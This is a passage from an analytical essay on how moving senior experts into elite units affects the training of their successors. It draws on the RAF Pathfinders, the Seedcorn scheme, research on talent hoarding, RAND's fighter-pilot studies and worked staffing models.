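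The large improvement came in 1943. The official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), attributes the advance in technique to the combination of three devices: Oboe, which guided aircraft by radio signals from Britain; H2S, an onboard radar; and coloured marker bombs. More and better aircraft also did much to increase the destruction. The number available with crews each day rose from about 500 at the start of 1943 to 974 in March 1944.

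The force still mattered with the new equipment, because Oboe could guide only a few aircraft at a time and some crews had to mark targets for the rest. Harris later conceded that the force's first months had brought a "very definite advance in technique", even though overall results had not visibly improved. But scarce equipment would have required a specialised force even if every crew had been equally good, so the Pathfinders are weaker evidence for concentrating scarce people.

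### The rival methods of No. 5 Group

Some of the most precise target marking was done outside the Pathfinder Force. Ralph Cochrane's No. 5 Group included 617 Squadron, which breached the Möhne and Eder dams in May 1943. Under Leonard Cheshire, the squadron later developed a way of marking targets from very low level, while the Pathfinders usually marked from much higher. Webster and Frankland judge that the night precision attacks of this period provided the operational basis for the bombing policies adopted after March 1944.

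Harris then moved some of the Pathfinder squadrons to 5 Group. Bennett wrote that this left his force with "very seriously reduced heavy marking strength" (quoted in RAF Pathfinders, *Harris transfers Pathfinder Squadrons to 5 Group*). The same page attributes the decision to the rivalry between Bennett and Cochrane.

5 Group's success is sometimes cited against elite forces, but it is a stronger argument against giving a single unit a monopoly. The group's 617 Squadron was also an elite force, and some of the war's best-known bomber pilots served in it. If Bennett had received every outstanding crew in 1942, 5 Group would have had fewer people to develop a rival method.

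We cannot tell from either side's figures whether Harris was right about the ordinary squadrons. Accuracy for Bomber Command as a whole doesn't show whether the squadrons that gave up crews became worse than those that gave up few. The case is also a poor guide to shortages years later. Bomber Command trained new crews in separate units, and an operational tour lasted five or six months, so a squadron could replace a crew far sooner than the Marine Corps could produce a gunnery sergeant. The longer-term harm may have been the loss of the experts themselves. RAF Pathfinders' *Bennett's Memoirs* gives Bennett's figure of 3,618 casualties by May 1945 for the Pathfinders and an associated force of light bombers. A crew also could not teach beginners while flying sixty operations in a row.

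### The claim that departures help juniors

In response to the worry about successors, supporters of concentration argue that one senior departure can give several people harder work. An organisation that promotes from within fills the vacancy with a deputy, then has to fill the deputy's post, and so on down. Without such a departure, a capable corporal may wait years for a sergeant's post, and may leave the service before one comes free.

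The other half of the claim is that people learn from responsibility. A junior who works under an excellent senior can leave the difficult decisions to that person. Slim feared that ordinary battalions would lose confidence, and the same could happen within a single battalion if its best sergeants took every hard job. Bufton also thought that crews in ordinary squadrons would work harder in the hope of joining the new force.

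IBM's experience gives some reason for caution, because the younger leaders it put in charge of new ventures often failed. They may have lacked connections more than ability, and running a venture is harder than taking over a familiar post. Still, people can be promoted before they are ready. If the claim is right, juniors whose seniors leave should reach senior posts earlier than similar juniors elsewhere and do the work at least as well. If they are promoted early but then perform worse or stop advancing, the vacancies have given them rank without the expected training.

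## The view that the outcome depends on the terms of transfer

Slim wanted good soldiers left in their battalions, while Kremer's model gives a reason to group the best workers together. A third view is that moving experts does lasting harm if they stop teaching or never return, and little harm otherwise. An organisation can influence both through the terms of the transfer, such as how many people each team gives up, how long they stay away and whether they train anyone in the new unit.

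If experts keep teaching and return on time, the organisation loses only some of their work for a while, so the view is almost true by definition. People disagree about whether an organisation can get such terms without asking too much of the new unit, and whether it can then keep to them. MARSOC, for example, moved from temporary postings to a permanent career path in 2011.

### The Seedcorn scheme

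Britain kept to the terms of its Seedcorn scheme for longer. In 2010 the government cancelled the Nimrod MRA4, a maritime patrol aircraft for hunting submarines and making long-range searches at sea. The project was hundreds of millions of pounds over budget and had serious technical problems. The RAF also retired the older Nimrod MR2. Paget, writing for the US Air Force's Air University, notes that the RAF then had no specialist maritime patrol aircraft for the first time in its history. The crews still had their skills, but they had no aircraft on which to practise or train successors.

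In 2011 the Ministry of Defence began posting experienced aircrew to the maritime patrol units of four allies under a programme called Seedcorn, although it had no plan to buy another maritime patrol aircraft. In a parliamentary answer reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, the ministry explained that building an experienced group of crews usually takes a long time, and that Seedcorn would shorten the wait if Britain ever wanted the capability back. The House of Commons Defence Committee thought the ministry was sending mixed messages. FlightGlobal reported in 2012 that the ministry denied any requirement for such an aircraft while admitting that the lack of one was a risk.

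A later answer on Parallel Parliament gives the number of RAF people doing this work with each ally on 1 April each year. The figures include ordinary exchange officers, who presumably account for the five people abroad in 2010.

| Year | United States | Canada | Australia | New Zealand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 2011 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 2012 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
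| 2013 | 21 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 38 |
| 2014 | 21 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 36 |
| 2015 | 21 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 34 |
| 2016 | 20 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 33 |

The scheme cost £3.2 million in 2012. By late 2015 it was expected to cost an average of £2.4 million a year over the next five years, including salaries, according to Allison, the editor of the UK Defence Journal. That is roughly £70,000 a year for each person abroad.

The largest group went to the US Navy, which was bringing Boeing's P-8A Poseidon into service. From 2012 an RAF team worked in the Navy's test squadron in Maryland, writing and flying tests, analysing the results and helping to develop tactics. According to an RAF account written before Britain's first Poseidon arrived, Seedcorn crews in America had flown more than 15,000 hours on the aircraft, and many operators had over 1,000 hours each. The crews had been sent abroad to preserve an existing skill,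 and they also learned to operate the new aircraft.

The government's 2015 defence review approved the purchase of nine Poseidons, according to the RAF. The following year Captain Tony Rossi, who ran the US Navy's P-8 programme, said at the Farnborough air show that Britain "will not be starting from a crawl", because its crews already had three to five years on the aircraft, the UK Defence Journal reported. Rossi had an interest in promoting the aircraft, but events over the next few years supported his claim. In 2019 Seedcorn and US Navy instructors taught people from 120 Squadron on a six-month course in Florida, the RAF reported at the time. The squadron also included Gary Banford, a Nimrod veteran who had spent recent years working with Australian forces, according to The Press and Journal. The RAF declared an initial operating capability on schedule on 1 April 2020.

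Few of the people posted abroad left the armed forces. Allison reproduces an answer showing that all 36 who had taken part were still serving on 1 November 2015. But only four were in Britain, and 31 were still with the allies. When the ministry later included the exchange officers, it counted three departures between 2010 and 2016.

Seedcorn preserved a group of experts but could not preserve a training pipeline. After all nine Poseidons had arrived, the RAF had three more aircraft than crews, and Aviation Week's Brian Everstine reported that full operation depended on training more crews in Britain. A few dozen experts can teach only so many people at once. This limit is the unit's absorption capacity, the number of newcomers its experienced staff can bring to full competence in a year. The fleet has since become busy. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Boeing P-8* (2025) gives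 an average of 17 operational missions a month over the previous year.

The scheme was also an easy case because the RAF had no maritime patrol aircraft at home, so no squadron there needed these people to fly or teach. Although Seedcorn is good evidence that experts can spend years away, improve their skills and come back to train others, it does little to show that a busy home organisation could spare them.

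### Caps and rotation

A cap limits the share of senior staff that any one team gives up. Canada did something similar in its own version of Seedcorn, which sends aircrew to RAF Lossiemouth in Scotland to train on the Poseidon. According to The Aurora's *RAF, RCAF blend ‘right mix’ as P8 conversion courses continue* (2025), the Canadian air force chose eight people from four squadrons, an average of two from each, so that those squadrons could keep up their own duties. The air force may not have set a formal limit.

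A cap on how many senior people each team gives up spreads the loss of teaching across teams but does not always reduce the total. Suppose four teams each have five senior people and eight juniors, and each senior person can train two juniors at a time. A new unit needs four senior people. If all four come from one team, the one who remains can train two of the eight juniors there, and the other six go untaught unless they move to another team. If each team gives up one person, the remaining four can still train all eight juniors, but only because every team had teaching time to spare. If each team had ten juniors, eight would go untaught across the four teams with or without the cap.

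A cap on how many people the new unit can take from any one place may force it to accept some second choices, because the people it most wants may all work together. The cap also prevents the unit from taking over a whole team that already works well together, as MARSOC did with the Force Reconnaissance Marines.

Rotation limits how long each person is away. Air forces used it in the Second World War to bring combat pilots home as instructors. A unit with 100 posts still keeps 100 people from the home organisation at any one time. But if it returns its corporals after three years, the home organisation gets most of the sergeants they would have become, and they bring a new skill with them.

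Fixed-term postings affect the new unit mainly by increasing the training it must provide. With three-year postings, a unit of 100 has to train about 33 newcomers a year. If people stayed until they left the service, and a tenth of them left each year, it would have to train ten. At the nearly $184,000 per enlisted Marine that CNA calculated for MARSOC, training would cost about $6 million a year instead of $1.8 million. Shorter postings also leave less time to use the training. A six-month course like the one for the Poseidon takes up a sixth of a three-year posting and half of a one-year posting.

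A guarantee of return works only if there is a post to return to, someone holds that post in the meantime, and the people who left want to come back. IBM's executives had a reason to leave a venture when their time was up, because their work there counted towards the company's top jobs.

### Training inside the new unit

The new unit can also take on some of the teaching that its experts used to do. The Seedcorn instructors in Florida trained people for 120 Squadron, but that training was for the new capability and did not replace lessons that a home squadron had lost. A teaching duty helps the home organisation only if it covers juniors who will work there. Those juniors should probably come to the new unit in person, given how much feedback the software engineers lost through distance.

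If 20 experts each teach for one day a week, the new unit is left with the working time of 16. Its leaders will find this loss hardest to accept in the first year, when they are under pressure to show results.

Creating junior posts alongside each senior one goes further, because the juniors learn from the work itself. Bufton's plan to mix picked and ordinary crews in the Pathfinders might have had a similar effect, though he later called crews who came straight from training units a deadweight. In the kind of work Kremer described, a beginner's mistake can spoil an expert's effort, so the new unit has to give juniors tasks where someone can catch their errors. The home organisation gains only if some of these juniors later move back. Otherwise the new unit has trained staff only for itself, and it may compete with the home organisation for recruits.

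### Replacing the people who leave

Backfill means filling a post left by someone who has moved to the new unit. If the new unit pays for it, its leaders have to consider whether each expert is worth the cost of a replacement as well as their own salary. However, an organisation can fill a post much sooner than it can develop someone able to teach. An organisation that promotes from within can get more from the money by spending it early, on extra juniors or on a deputy who starts while the expert is still there to train them.

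Direct tests of funded backfill are hard to find, but some evidence suggests that managers would welcome it. Haegele (2022), in *Talent Hoarding in Organizations*, surveyed managers at a large European manufacturer about what would make them more likely to support their workers' careers. The most common answer, chosen by 68 percent, was easier replacement of workers who leave. The firm was slow to replace people. For the quarter of workers who were slowest to replace, filling the post took more than 140 days on average, not counting the time the newcomer needed to learn the job.

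The RAF relied partly on outside hiring to staff the Poseidon and invited former aircrew to return. *Keeping Skill Sets Alive While Waiting for a Replacement Aircraft* (Laird, 2016) quotes a ministry statement that 12 people who had worked on the Nimrod had rejoined by November 2016. These recruits already knew the RAF and the work, though they still had to learn the aircraft. Their numbers were limited because nobody had trained new Nimrod crews since 2010. The government also planned to train a small number of Royal Navy specialists on the Poseidon, according to an answer on Parallel Parliament. Using Navy specialists means the RAF needs fewer of its own, but it may leave the Navy short.

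### When managers keep their best people

An organisation can also move too few people. Talent hoarding occurs when managers stop good workers from moving to jobs where they would be more useful. Firms rely on managers to spot talent, but they judge those managers on their teams' results, so a manager who lets a strong worker transfer bears the loss and gets little of the benefit.

Haegele puts this into a simple model. A manager who hoards lowers a worker's chance of leaving by

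(*α* − *ᾱ*) / *φ*

where *α* is the worker's productivity, *ᾱ* is the expected productivity of a replacement from outside, and *φ* measures how costly the manager finds hoarding. Managers therefore hold hardest to their best people. Good backfill raises *ᾱ* and reduces hoarding, and so does anything that raises *φ*, such as a greater risk of being caught.

She tested the model with records of more than 30,000 white-collar and management employees in Germany from 2015 to 2018. She also surveyed managers. 62 percent responded, and 75 percent of those said that leaders at least sometimes need to dissuade a team member from looking at jobs in another department. The question was about leaders in general, so the result does not show that three quarters of these managers hoard staff themselves.

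Her second measure used ratings rather than managers' own accounts. Each manager gave workers a private rating for performance and a public rating for potential, which the firm circulated to other departments. Haegele predicted each worker's public rating from the private one and the worker's characteristics, then looked for managers whose public ratings were consistently lower than predicted. Managers whose pay depended heavily on team results were 31 percent more likely to be in the third with the most suspicious ratings, and managers with four or fewer people in their team were 38 percent more likely.

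To measure the effect on workers, she used 1,359 cases in which a manager moved to another job in the firm, since a manager who is about to leave has no reason to hold on to the team. In an ordinary quarter, 2.9 percent of workers applied for another internal job. In the quarter of a manager's move, that rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, or 78 percent. It rose by 4.4 points among the best-qualified 25 percent of workers and by only 0.8 points among the least qualified. Applications returned to normal one quarter later.

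Haegele then estimated what share of the extra applicants were hired by dividing the rise in hiring by the rise in applications. For every 100 workers, a manager's move led to about 2.3 extra applications and 1.1 extra internal moves. By her exact estimate, 49.1 percent of the extra applicants got a new job, compared with 27.6 percent of applicants on average. About 18 percent of the extra applicants both got a job and outperformed their new teammates a year later.

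Workers might also apply because they are loyal to the departing manager or think that the team is in trouble. But managers' moves hardly changed the number of workers who left the firm, and applications did not rise when a manager tried to move and failed. Haegele accepts that other causes may explain part of the increase. Her study also covers ordinary job changes in one firm, and she did not measure what happened to the juniors in teams that lost a strong worker. The study shows that hoarding keeps good people out of jobs they could do well, but it does not show that every manager who resists a transfer is wrong.

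A new unit should avoid relying on managers to nominate people. It also needs to protect those who apply directly, because 41 percent of the workers Haegele surveyed were afraid to apply for internal jobs in case their manager found out.

A cap on transfers can make the problem worse by giving a manager who hoards staff a respectable reason to refuse. The manager can send the weakest person who qualifies and then say the team has met its quota. If the limit is one senior person in five, a team with four senior people need not release anyone, and Haegele found more hoarding in small teams. A cap is harder to abuse if it fixes only the number who leave and the new unit chooses among volunteers. Someone whose results do not depend on the team should decide on exceptions.

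Haegele warns that managers may invest less in training if weaker control over transfers makes it easier for their people to leave. Guaranteeing the expert's return or funding a replacement reduces that risk, because it compensates the manager for the loss.

### Whether the terms survive pressure

Critics of such terms can reply that a busy organisation drops them first. Cancelling a lesson or extending a posting helps immediately, while the harm appears years later, often under a different manager. In Haegele's survey, 66 percent of managers named the need to put short-term targets first as a reason leaders may neglect their workers' development. The Marine reconnaissance units had courses for future leaders but could not spare people to attend them.

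Britain's F-35 fighter programme had a similar problem with instructors. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the programme had filled only five of its 16 flying instructor posts in 2025, Naval Technology reports. The programme was also short of pilots and engineers, so instructors may simply have been hard to find, but a formal duty to teach still trains nobody if the post is empty.

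Seedcorn's funding was insecure too. In February 2015 the ministry had a figure of £2.5 million for the coming financial year, and the minister described later funding as "yet to be determined" in an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Air Force* (2015). The scheme survived, probably in part because no British patrol squadron was asking for its people back and ending the scheme would have saved only a few million pounds a year.

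Where the home organisation and the new unit want the same people, someone with authority over both, as Portal had over Harris and the Air Ministry staff in 1942, needs to enforce the terms. That person needs to know how many people are qualified for each senior post at home and what the new unit is producing. An end date in the original posting order also helps, because the new unit then has to ask for an extension instead of just not sending someone back. Money for replacements is safer if the organisation commits it before the transfer, when the new unit still needs the home organisation's agreement.

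Managers are also more likely to keep to terms that benefit them. In Haegele's survey, 52 percent said more recognition would make them more likely to develop their people, while 21 percent chose financial incentives. She suggested in the American Economic Association's *When managers try to keep their best workers from moving into other departments* (2026) that firms could give awards for developing talent or include it in managers' evaluations.

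A reputation for promoting people may help a manager recruit. Fortune (2024) describes research from Cornell and Pennsylvania State University in which managers who had promoted more of their people in the previous year attracted about 9 percent more internal applicants. Recruiting Headlines' *Is your employer guilty of talent hoarding?* reports that the researchers, Keller and Dlugos, studied nearly 100,000 applications and found that managers kept this advantage when they changed jobs. A manager who releases a good person can therefore expect a somewhat better choice of successors, provided the organisation lets the manager fill the post.

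## How the teaching time of senior staff limits growth: a worked model

The three views disagree partly about what limits the supply of new senior staff. If the limit is the number of good recruits, or the money to pay them, an organisation can move experts to a new unit and still produce as many successors. If the limit is the time senior staff have to teach, each expert who stops teaching means fewer people qualify some years later. A simple staffing model shows how large that shortfall could be and when it would appear.

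### The model

Suppose an organisation has *S* senior staff, each training *r* juniors at a time. Training lasts *T* years and a share *p* of trainees qualify. Each year a share *a* of senior staff leave the organisation altogether, for example to retire. The organisation has *r* × *S* trainees, and if they are spread evenly over the years of training, one in *T* of them finishes each year. The number of new senior staff a year is therefore

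*r* × *p* × *S* / *T*

while *a* × *S* senior people leave.

An invented organisation has 100 senior staff and 0.6 trainees for each of them, or 60 in total. If training lasts four years, 15 trainees finish each year. If 80 percent of those qualify, 12 become senior. If 10 percent of senior staff leave each year, the organisation gains 12 and loses 10, so the number of senior staff grows slowly.

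The organisation then moves 30 senior people to a new unit, where they teach nobody. The 70 who remain can train 42 juniors, of whom 10.5 finish and 8.4 qualify each year. About ten senior people still leave the two units each year, and those who leave the new unit also need replacing. The organisation is now on course to lose 1.6 senior people a year, where before it gained two.

### When the shortage appears

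Nobody would see this loss for about four years, because the 60 juniors already in training continue to qualify at 12 a year, provided the remaining teachers can cope with extra trainees for a while. Only recruitment falls immediately, from 15 people a year to 10.5. The table shows the total number of senior staff in both units if the new unit stays at 30 and the organisation matches each year's recruitment to the number of teachers it has.

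| Years after the transfer | Senior staff without the transfer | Senior staff with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 107 | 107 |
| 6 | 110 | 103 |
| 8 | 113 | 100 |
| 10 | 116 | 98 |

The total does not fall below 100 until the ninth year, when the organisation has about 15 fewer senior people than it would otherwise have. A three-year study would find no harm even if the model were exactly right. Recruitment drops in the first year, so it gives an earlier warning.

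If the remaining teachers cannot take extra trainees, the organisation has to stop recruiting for more than a year, and four years later it is missing a whole class of new seniors. Keeping all 60 trainees and teaching each one less does not avoid the problem. If training slows in proportion, it takes 5.7 years instead of four, and 60 trainees again produce 8.4 new seniors a year.

In this simple version, if the new unit closed after three years and all 30 experts went back to teaching, the shortfall would come in years five to seven, after they had returned. The organisation would have 108 senior people in year ten instead of 116, but it would be growing again.

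### The break-even share

The average senior person in the example stays ten years and trains 1.2 successors in that time. The organisation needs only one successor for each person who leaves, so it can give up a sixth of its teaching before its numbers start to fall. In symbols, if a share *c* of senior staff move and stop teaching, new seniors just match departures when

(1 − *c*) × *r* × *p* / *T* = *a*

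which gives a break-even share of

*c* = 1 − *aT*/(*rp*) = 1 − 0.4/0.48 = 1/6

The organisation could move 16 people, but not 30.

If the people who move continue to teach at a fraction *h* of the normal rate, the break-even share rises to

*c* = (1 − *aT*/(*rp*)) / (1 − *h*)

If the staff who move keep teaching at half the normal rate, up to one third of senior staff can move without the organisation shrinking. Moving 30 people would then leave the equivalent of 85 full teachers, who could train 51 juniors and produce 10.2 new seniors a year, slightly more than the ten who leave. Requiring the staff who move to teach the home organisation's juniors one or two days a week could therefore decide whether the organisation grows or shrinks.

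Breaking even is a low standard, because the total includes senior staff in the new unit. An organisation that moves 16 people and breaks even has 84 senior staff outside the unit and no growth to replace the 16 who moved. A unit with 30 permanent posts takes up a growing share of senior staff as the organisation shrinks, so the decline eventually speeds up. On these assumptions, an organisation would need 180 senior staff to support such a unit indefinitely.

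### Which assumptions matter most

The break-even share depends on the small difference between 12 arrivals and 10 departures, so modest changes in the assumptions alter it a lot. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time when experts teach nobody after they move.

| Change to the example | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| No change | 17% |
| Training takes three years | 38% |
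| Training takes five years | None: the organisation shrinks anyway |
| Each senior person trains 0.75 juniors | 33% |
| 90% of trainees qualify | 26% |
| 8% of senior staff leave each year | 33% |
| 12% of senior staff leave each year | 0% |
| Two outside hires a year for every 100 senior staff | 33% |
| Five outside hires a year for every 100 senior staff | 58% |

Few organisations know to within 25% how many juniors their senior staff can train, so the one-sixth figure is unsuitable as a general rule. It is safer to conclude that an organisation that only just replaces its leavers can spare very little of its senior staff's teaching time, whatever its size.

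Even a few outside hires have a large effect. In the example with 30 people away, fewer than two experienced hires a year would stop the decline. The model is therefore a poor fit for an organisation that can easily recruit experts from competitors, and a better fit for the Marine Corps. A hire counts in full only if the person arrives ready to teach.

Faster training helps if it saves teachers' time. If a course halves the length of training by doubling the supervision each trainee gets, *r*/*T* stays the same, so the course produces no more senior staff than before. Better teaching materials or practice equipment could shorten training without requiring more supervision.

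The model also assumes that teachers are already at their limit. Suppose instead that each could train 0.9 juniors without the training getting worse, but the organisation recruits only enough people to keep 60 in training. After the transfer, the remaining 70 teachers could train 63, so all 60 could still be trained. People who expect the gaps to fill are in effect assuming this kind of spare capacity.

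A less obvious assumption works in the other direction. The example supposes that when 30 people leave, the home organisation gives up their other work as well as their teaching, but often it cannot. Suppose senior staff spend one day in five teaching, so 100 of them do 80 people's worth of other work, and the organisation still needs all of it done. If ten leave, the other 90 have ten people's worth of time for teaching instead of 20, and the number of trainees halves. The break-even share falls from one sixth to one thirtieth. Before moving anyone, an organisation should probably ask which work the home teams will stop doing.

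### Fighter pilots and the limit on newcomers

The US Air Force is a useful real case because new fighter pilots finish their training in ordinary squadrons, flying with experienced colleagues. The RAND Corporation, which does research for the US armed forces, has studied how many newcomers those squadrons can absorb. Its report *The Air Force Pilot Shortage* (Taylor, Moore and Roll, 2000) starts with the shortage in 1999, when the service was more than 1,200 pilots short, over 8 percent of its requirement. Since fiscal year 1997, the Air Force had lost three pilots for every two it trained. All the missing pilots were experienced, because new pilots could not leave until they had served for several years.

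A fighter pilot counted as experienced after 500 hours in the aircraft. This normally took about 32 months of a first posting that lasted around three years. Until then the pilot flew as a wingman under a flight lead, an experienced pilot who led the formation. The Air Force wanted at least 45 percent of each squadron's pilots to be experienced and treated 40 percent as the absolute minimum.

Taylor and colleagues modelled an F-16 squadron with 18 aircraft. Flight leads and instructors needed 12.5 flights a month to maintain their own skills. When 65 percent of the squadron was experienced, they had to fly 13.0 times a month to do this and supervise everyone else. At 40 percent, they had to fly 18.0 times, and the squadron as a whole needed almost 20 percent more flights. Squadrons could not provide the extra flights because they were short of engines, spare parts and experienced mechanics.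 They were already flying fewer hours than they had budgeted for.

With a fixed number of flights, wingmen in the model flew less than the squadron average once the experienced share fell below about 60 percent, because every wingman's flight also needs a flight lead. In a simplified case, a squadron has two wingmen for every flight lead and averages 17 hours a month per pilot, so each group of three has 51 hours to share. The lead takes half, or 25.5 hours, and each wingman gets 12.75. Reaching 500 hours then takes a wingman more than 42 months instead of 32, and the pilot's first posting ends before that. With three wingmen for every lead, reaching 500 hours takes four years.

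Skills also fade between flights. A pilot who flies too seldom spends some flights relearning old skills, so 500 hours gained slowly may be worth less than 500 gained at the normal rate.

### A shortage that feeds on itself

The staffing model fixed training at four years, but in a fighter squadron a shortage of experienced pilots lengthens training, which keeps more pilots inexperienced and worsens the shortage. Taylor and colleagues called this a "slippery slope". Their calculation started with squadrons in which 50 percent of pilots were experienced and added 370 new pilots a year across the Air Force, the number it needed to fill its fighter posts. If the new pilots had gained flying hours at the normal rate, the experienced share would have settled between 40 and 45 percent. When the calculation allowed for their slower progress, the share fell below 25 percent.

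Training more beginners could therefore make a pilot shortage worse. *Hurry Up and Wait*, a later RAND dissertation on the same problem, describes a dilemma in which the Air Force needs more experienced pilots than it has in order to produce more of them.

Taylor and colleagues found only a few remedies. Squadrons could fly more or take fewer newcomers. The Air Force could also send some newcomers to the Air National Guard and the Reserve, where more than 95 percent of the pilots in fighter squadrons were experienced. Sending 40 of the 370 there each year would remove most of the effect, because these squadrons had many more potential teachers for each beginner. The squadrons would still need extra flying hours and supervisors. The Air Force had done something similar in the early 1980s without adding resources, and the new pilots flew much less than their contemporaries in regular squadrons.

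In April 1999 the Air Force's senior generals considered RAND's results and cut the number of new fighter pilots to 330 a year, with 30 going to the Guard and Reserve. They also raised the minimum goal for experience to between 55 and 60 percent. RAND projected that these changes would keep the squadrons stable if they flew all their budgeted hours, but that the decline would return if they fell short by two hours per crew per month.

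Fewer trainees now also mean fewer experienced pilots later. Air Force Magazine (2014) pointed out that a squadron with too few beginners is absorbing fewer than it could. According to *Fighter Drawdown Dynamics* (Taylor, Bigelow and Ausink, RAND, 2009), the Air Force had too many pilots after the Cold War, in the early 1990s, so it trained fewer and closed a training base. By 1996 it wanted to almost double the number of new fighter pilots, but it no longer had the base it needed to do so. The small classes of the early 1990s had also led to shortages in particular grades and specialties.

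In the 2009 study, RAND expected the Air Force's fighter fleet to shrink to fewer than 1,000 aircraft by 2016, 32 percent of its 1989 size, while staff jobs and drones needed more pilots. RAND concluded that the number of newcomers would have to fall below 200 a year, although the official goal had remained at 330 until 2007. If squadrons took more than they could absorb, newcomers would finish their first posting without enough experience for the next job and would wait longer for another chance to fly.

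Both studies rest on simulations, and the Air Force changed its plans before anyone could observe the full decline that Taylor and colleagues projected. Teaching time was also only part of the constraint, because with more working aircraft the flight leads could have flown more often and supervised everyone. But the studies do establish that a squadron can fill every cockpit and still be unable to train its next flight leads on time. The problem persists. In *Want Combat Airpower?* (2025), the Mitchell Institute, which campaigns for air power, calls the pilot corps too small to sustain a healthy combat force.

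### New aircraft and new definitions of experience

A new type of aircraft can cause the same problem if its first squadron takes only experienced pilots. RAND's estimates from 2000 allow a rough calculation. Suppose four existing squadrons have 120 pilots, of whom 72, or 60 percent, are experienced. The new squadron takes 20 of the experienced pilots. If newcomers replace them, the old squadrons have 52 experienced pilots out of 120, or 43 percent.

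In RAND's model, wingmen flew about 1.5 hours a month less than the average when half the squadron was experienced, and about 3.3 hours less when 35 percent was. At 43 percent, the gap would be roughly 2.3 hours, and a newcomer would take about 37 months to reach 500 hours, slightly longer than a three-year posting. Leaving the 20 places empty would keep the experienced share at 52 percent, but the old squadrons would be a sixth below strength. The new squadron could help by accepting beginners as soon as its own pilots knew the aircraft well enough to teach.

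Simulators might raise the limit, because each flight lead could train more people if simulator sessions replaced some supervised flights. In *Absorbing and Developing Qualified Fighter Pilots*, Marken, Taylor and colleagues (2007) reported that time in advanced simulators had become an important part of the experience needed for flying jobs, and suggested that the Air Force measure and credit that time.

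Redefining who counts as experienced can also change the figures without changing anyone's ability. In 2018 the Air Force adopted a definition based on the number of flights. Simulations in *Independent Review and Assessment of the Air Force Ready Aircrew Program* (Walsh, Taylor and Ausink, 2019) found that pilots might take longer to qualify as experienced under this definition. An organisation under pressure would be tempted to do the opposite and call people senior sooner. Its shortage would disappear from the figures, but the new seniors might still need supervision.

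### How a temporary diversion can cause a permanent loss

In the staffing model, the organisation recovered when the 30 experts came back, but a model of product development shows how an organisation could fail to recover even after everyone returns. Repenning (2001), in *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development*, studied why engineers often abandon careful planning to fix late problems, a habit managers call fire fighting.

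In his model, a company launches one product a year and each product takes two years. Engineers spend the first year on preparation, such as finding out what customers want, and the second on design and testing. The company always has one product in each stage. When time is short, engineers prioritise the product nearest to launch, so they skip preparation for the next one. That product then reaches the design stage with more mistakes, which take more time to correct and leave even less time for preparation.

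Let *f* be the share of preparation that engineers completed for a product. The share of its design tasks that go wrong is

*u* + *v*(1 − *f*)

where *u* is the error rate that remains after full preparation and *v* is the extra error rate when there is none. If a product has *D* design tasks and a share *e* go wrong at each attempt, engineers need *D*/(1 − *e*) attempts to get them all right, because some corrections fail too. With *C* preparation tasks and enough engineers to do *K* tasks a year, the share of preparation they complete for the next product is

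[*K* − *D*/(1 − *u* − *v*(1 − *f*))] / *C*

and it cannot go below zero or above one.

In an invented example, *C* is 50, *D* is 90, *u* is 0.1, *v* is 0.4 and *K* is 160. After full preparation, design takes 90/0.9 = 100 tasks. That leaves time for 60 preparation tasks, more than the 50 needed, so the company can continue this way indefinitely. With no preparation, design takes 90/0.5 = 180 tasks, more than the engineers can do, so they never have time to prepare. The tipping point is at about 30 percent of full preparation. A company that starts above it does more preparation each year, and one that starts below it does less.

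Suppose the company lends a quarter of its engineers to a new unit for one year. The remaining engineers can do 120 tasks. The current product takes 100, leaving 20 for preparation, or 40 percent of what the next product needs. When the engineers return, preparation rises to 47 percent of what is needed, then 59, 75, 95 and finally 100. If the company instead lends 30 percent of its engineers, preparation falls to 24 percent. It keeps falling after they return, to 18 percent the next year, then 5, then zero.

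In his own simulations, Repenning added work instead of removing people. The simulated company gradually recovered from a single year with 20 percent more tasks, but never from one with 25 percent more. His equations depend on the ratio of work to capacity, so a year with 25 percent more work has the same effect as a year with a fifth fewer engineers. These figures depend on the settings he chose and are not estimates for real companies.

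Recovery requires two things. The company's normal capacity must cover full preparation and the design work that follows it:

*K* ≥ *C* + *D*/(1 − *u*)

The company's level of preparation must also still be above the tipping point when the diversion ends. If it has fallen below, restoring the old number of engineers is not enough. Once preparation has stopped, *K* has to exceed *D*/(1 − *u* − *v*), or 180 in the example, before engineers have any time for it. Getting back above the tipping point in a single year would require a capacity of about 195, 22 percent more than the company had before it lent anyone out. The company could also cut its workload for a while. Spare capacity beforehand makes either measure less likely to be necessary, because it lowers the tipping point and lets the company absorb a larger shock.

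Repenning also proposed a reason why managers do not learn to avoid the trap. Moving engineers to a product that is behind schedule helps it quickly and visibly, while the damage to later products is delayed and hard to trace. Drawing on psychological research, he argued that managers would tend to blame the engineers for poor results and demand more of them, which would raise the workload again.

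The model has no trainees, so it applies to senior staff only by analogy. Teaching, like preparation, saves work later and is easy to postpone. Juniors who are taught too little make more mistakes, and correcting those mistakes takes time that senior staff could have spent teaching. RAND's work on fighter squadrons is better evidence for such a spiral in training, because it tracks the hours pilots need and the flights available.

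If the analogy holds, returning experts must have time for the urgent work, a full teaching load and the extra help that poorly trained juniors need. If an organisation had no time to spare before the transfer, putting everyone back in their old posts will not be enough.

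## What happens to juniors when senior people leave

When an experienced sergeant leaves a platoon, a corporal may get his job, but the privates lose the person who corrected their mistakes. Critics of concentrating experts focus on the lost teaching and supporters on the vacancy, and both may be right about the same departure, because these are separate effects that often fall on different people. The corporal moves up within weeks, while the effect on the privates takes years to show.

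Managers choose whom to transfer, and people often leave teams that are already in trouble, so simply comparing teams that lost senior people with teams that kept them would be misleading. Economists have instead studied departures unrelated to how promising the juniors were, such as political purges and sudden deaths. They have also studied the reverse case, in which pension reforms kept older workers in their jobs.

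### Doctoral students who lost their professors

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most German professors. By the end of 1934, universities had dismissed 41 of their 224 mathematics professors. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody in that period. In *Quality matters*, Waldinger (2010) used these differences to measure how much a department's quality affects its doctoral students.

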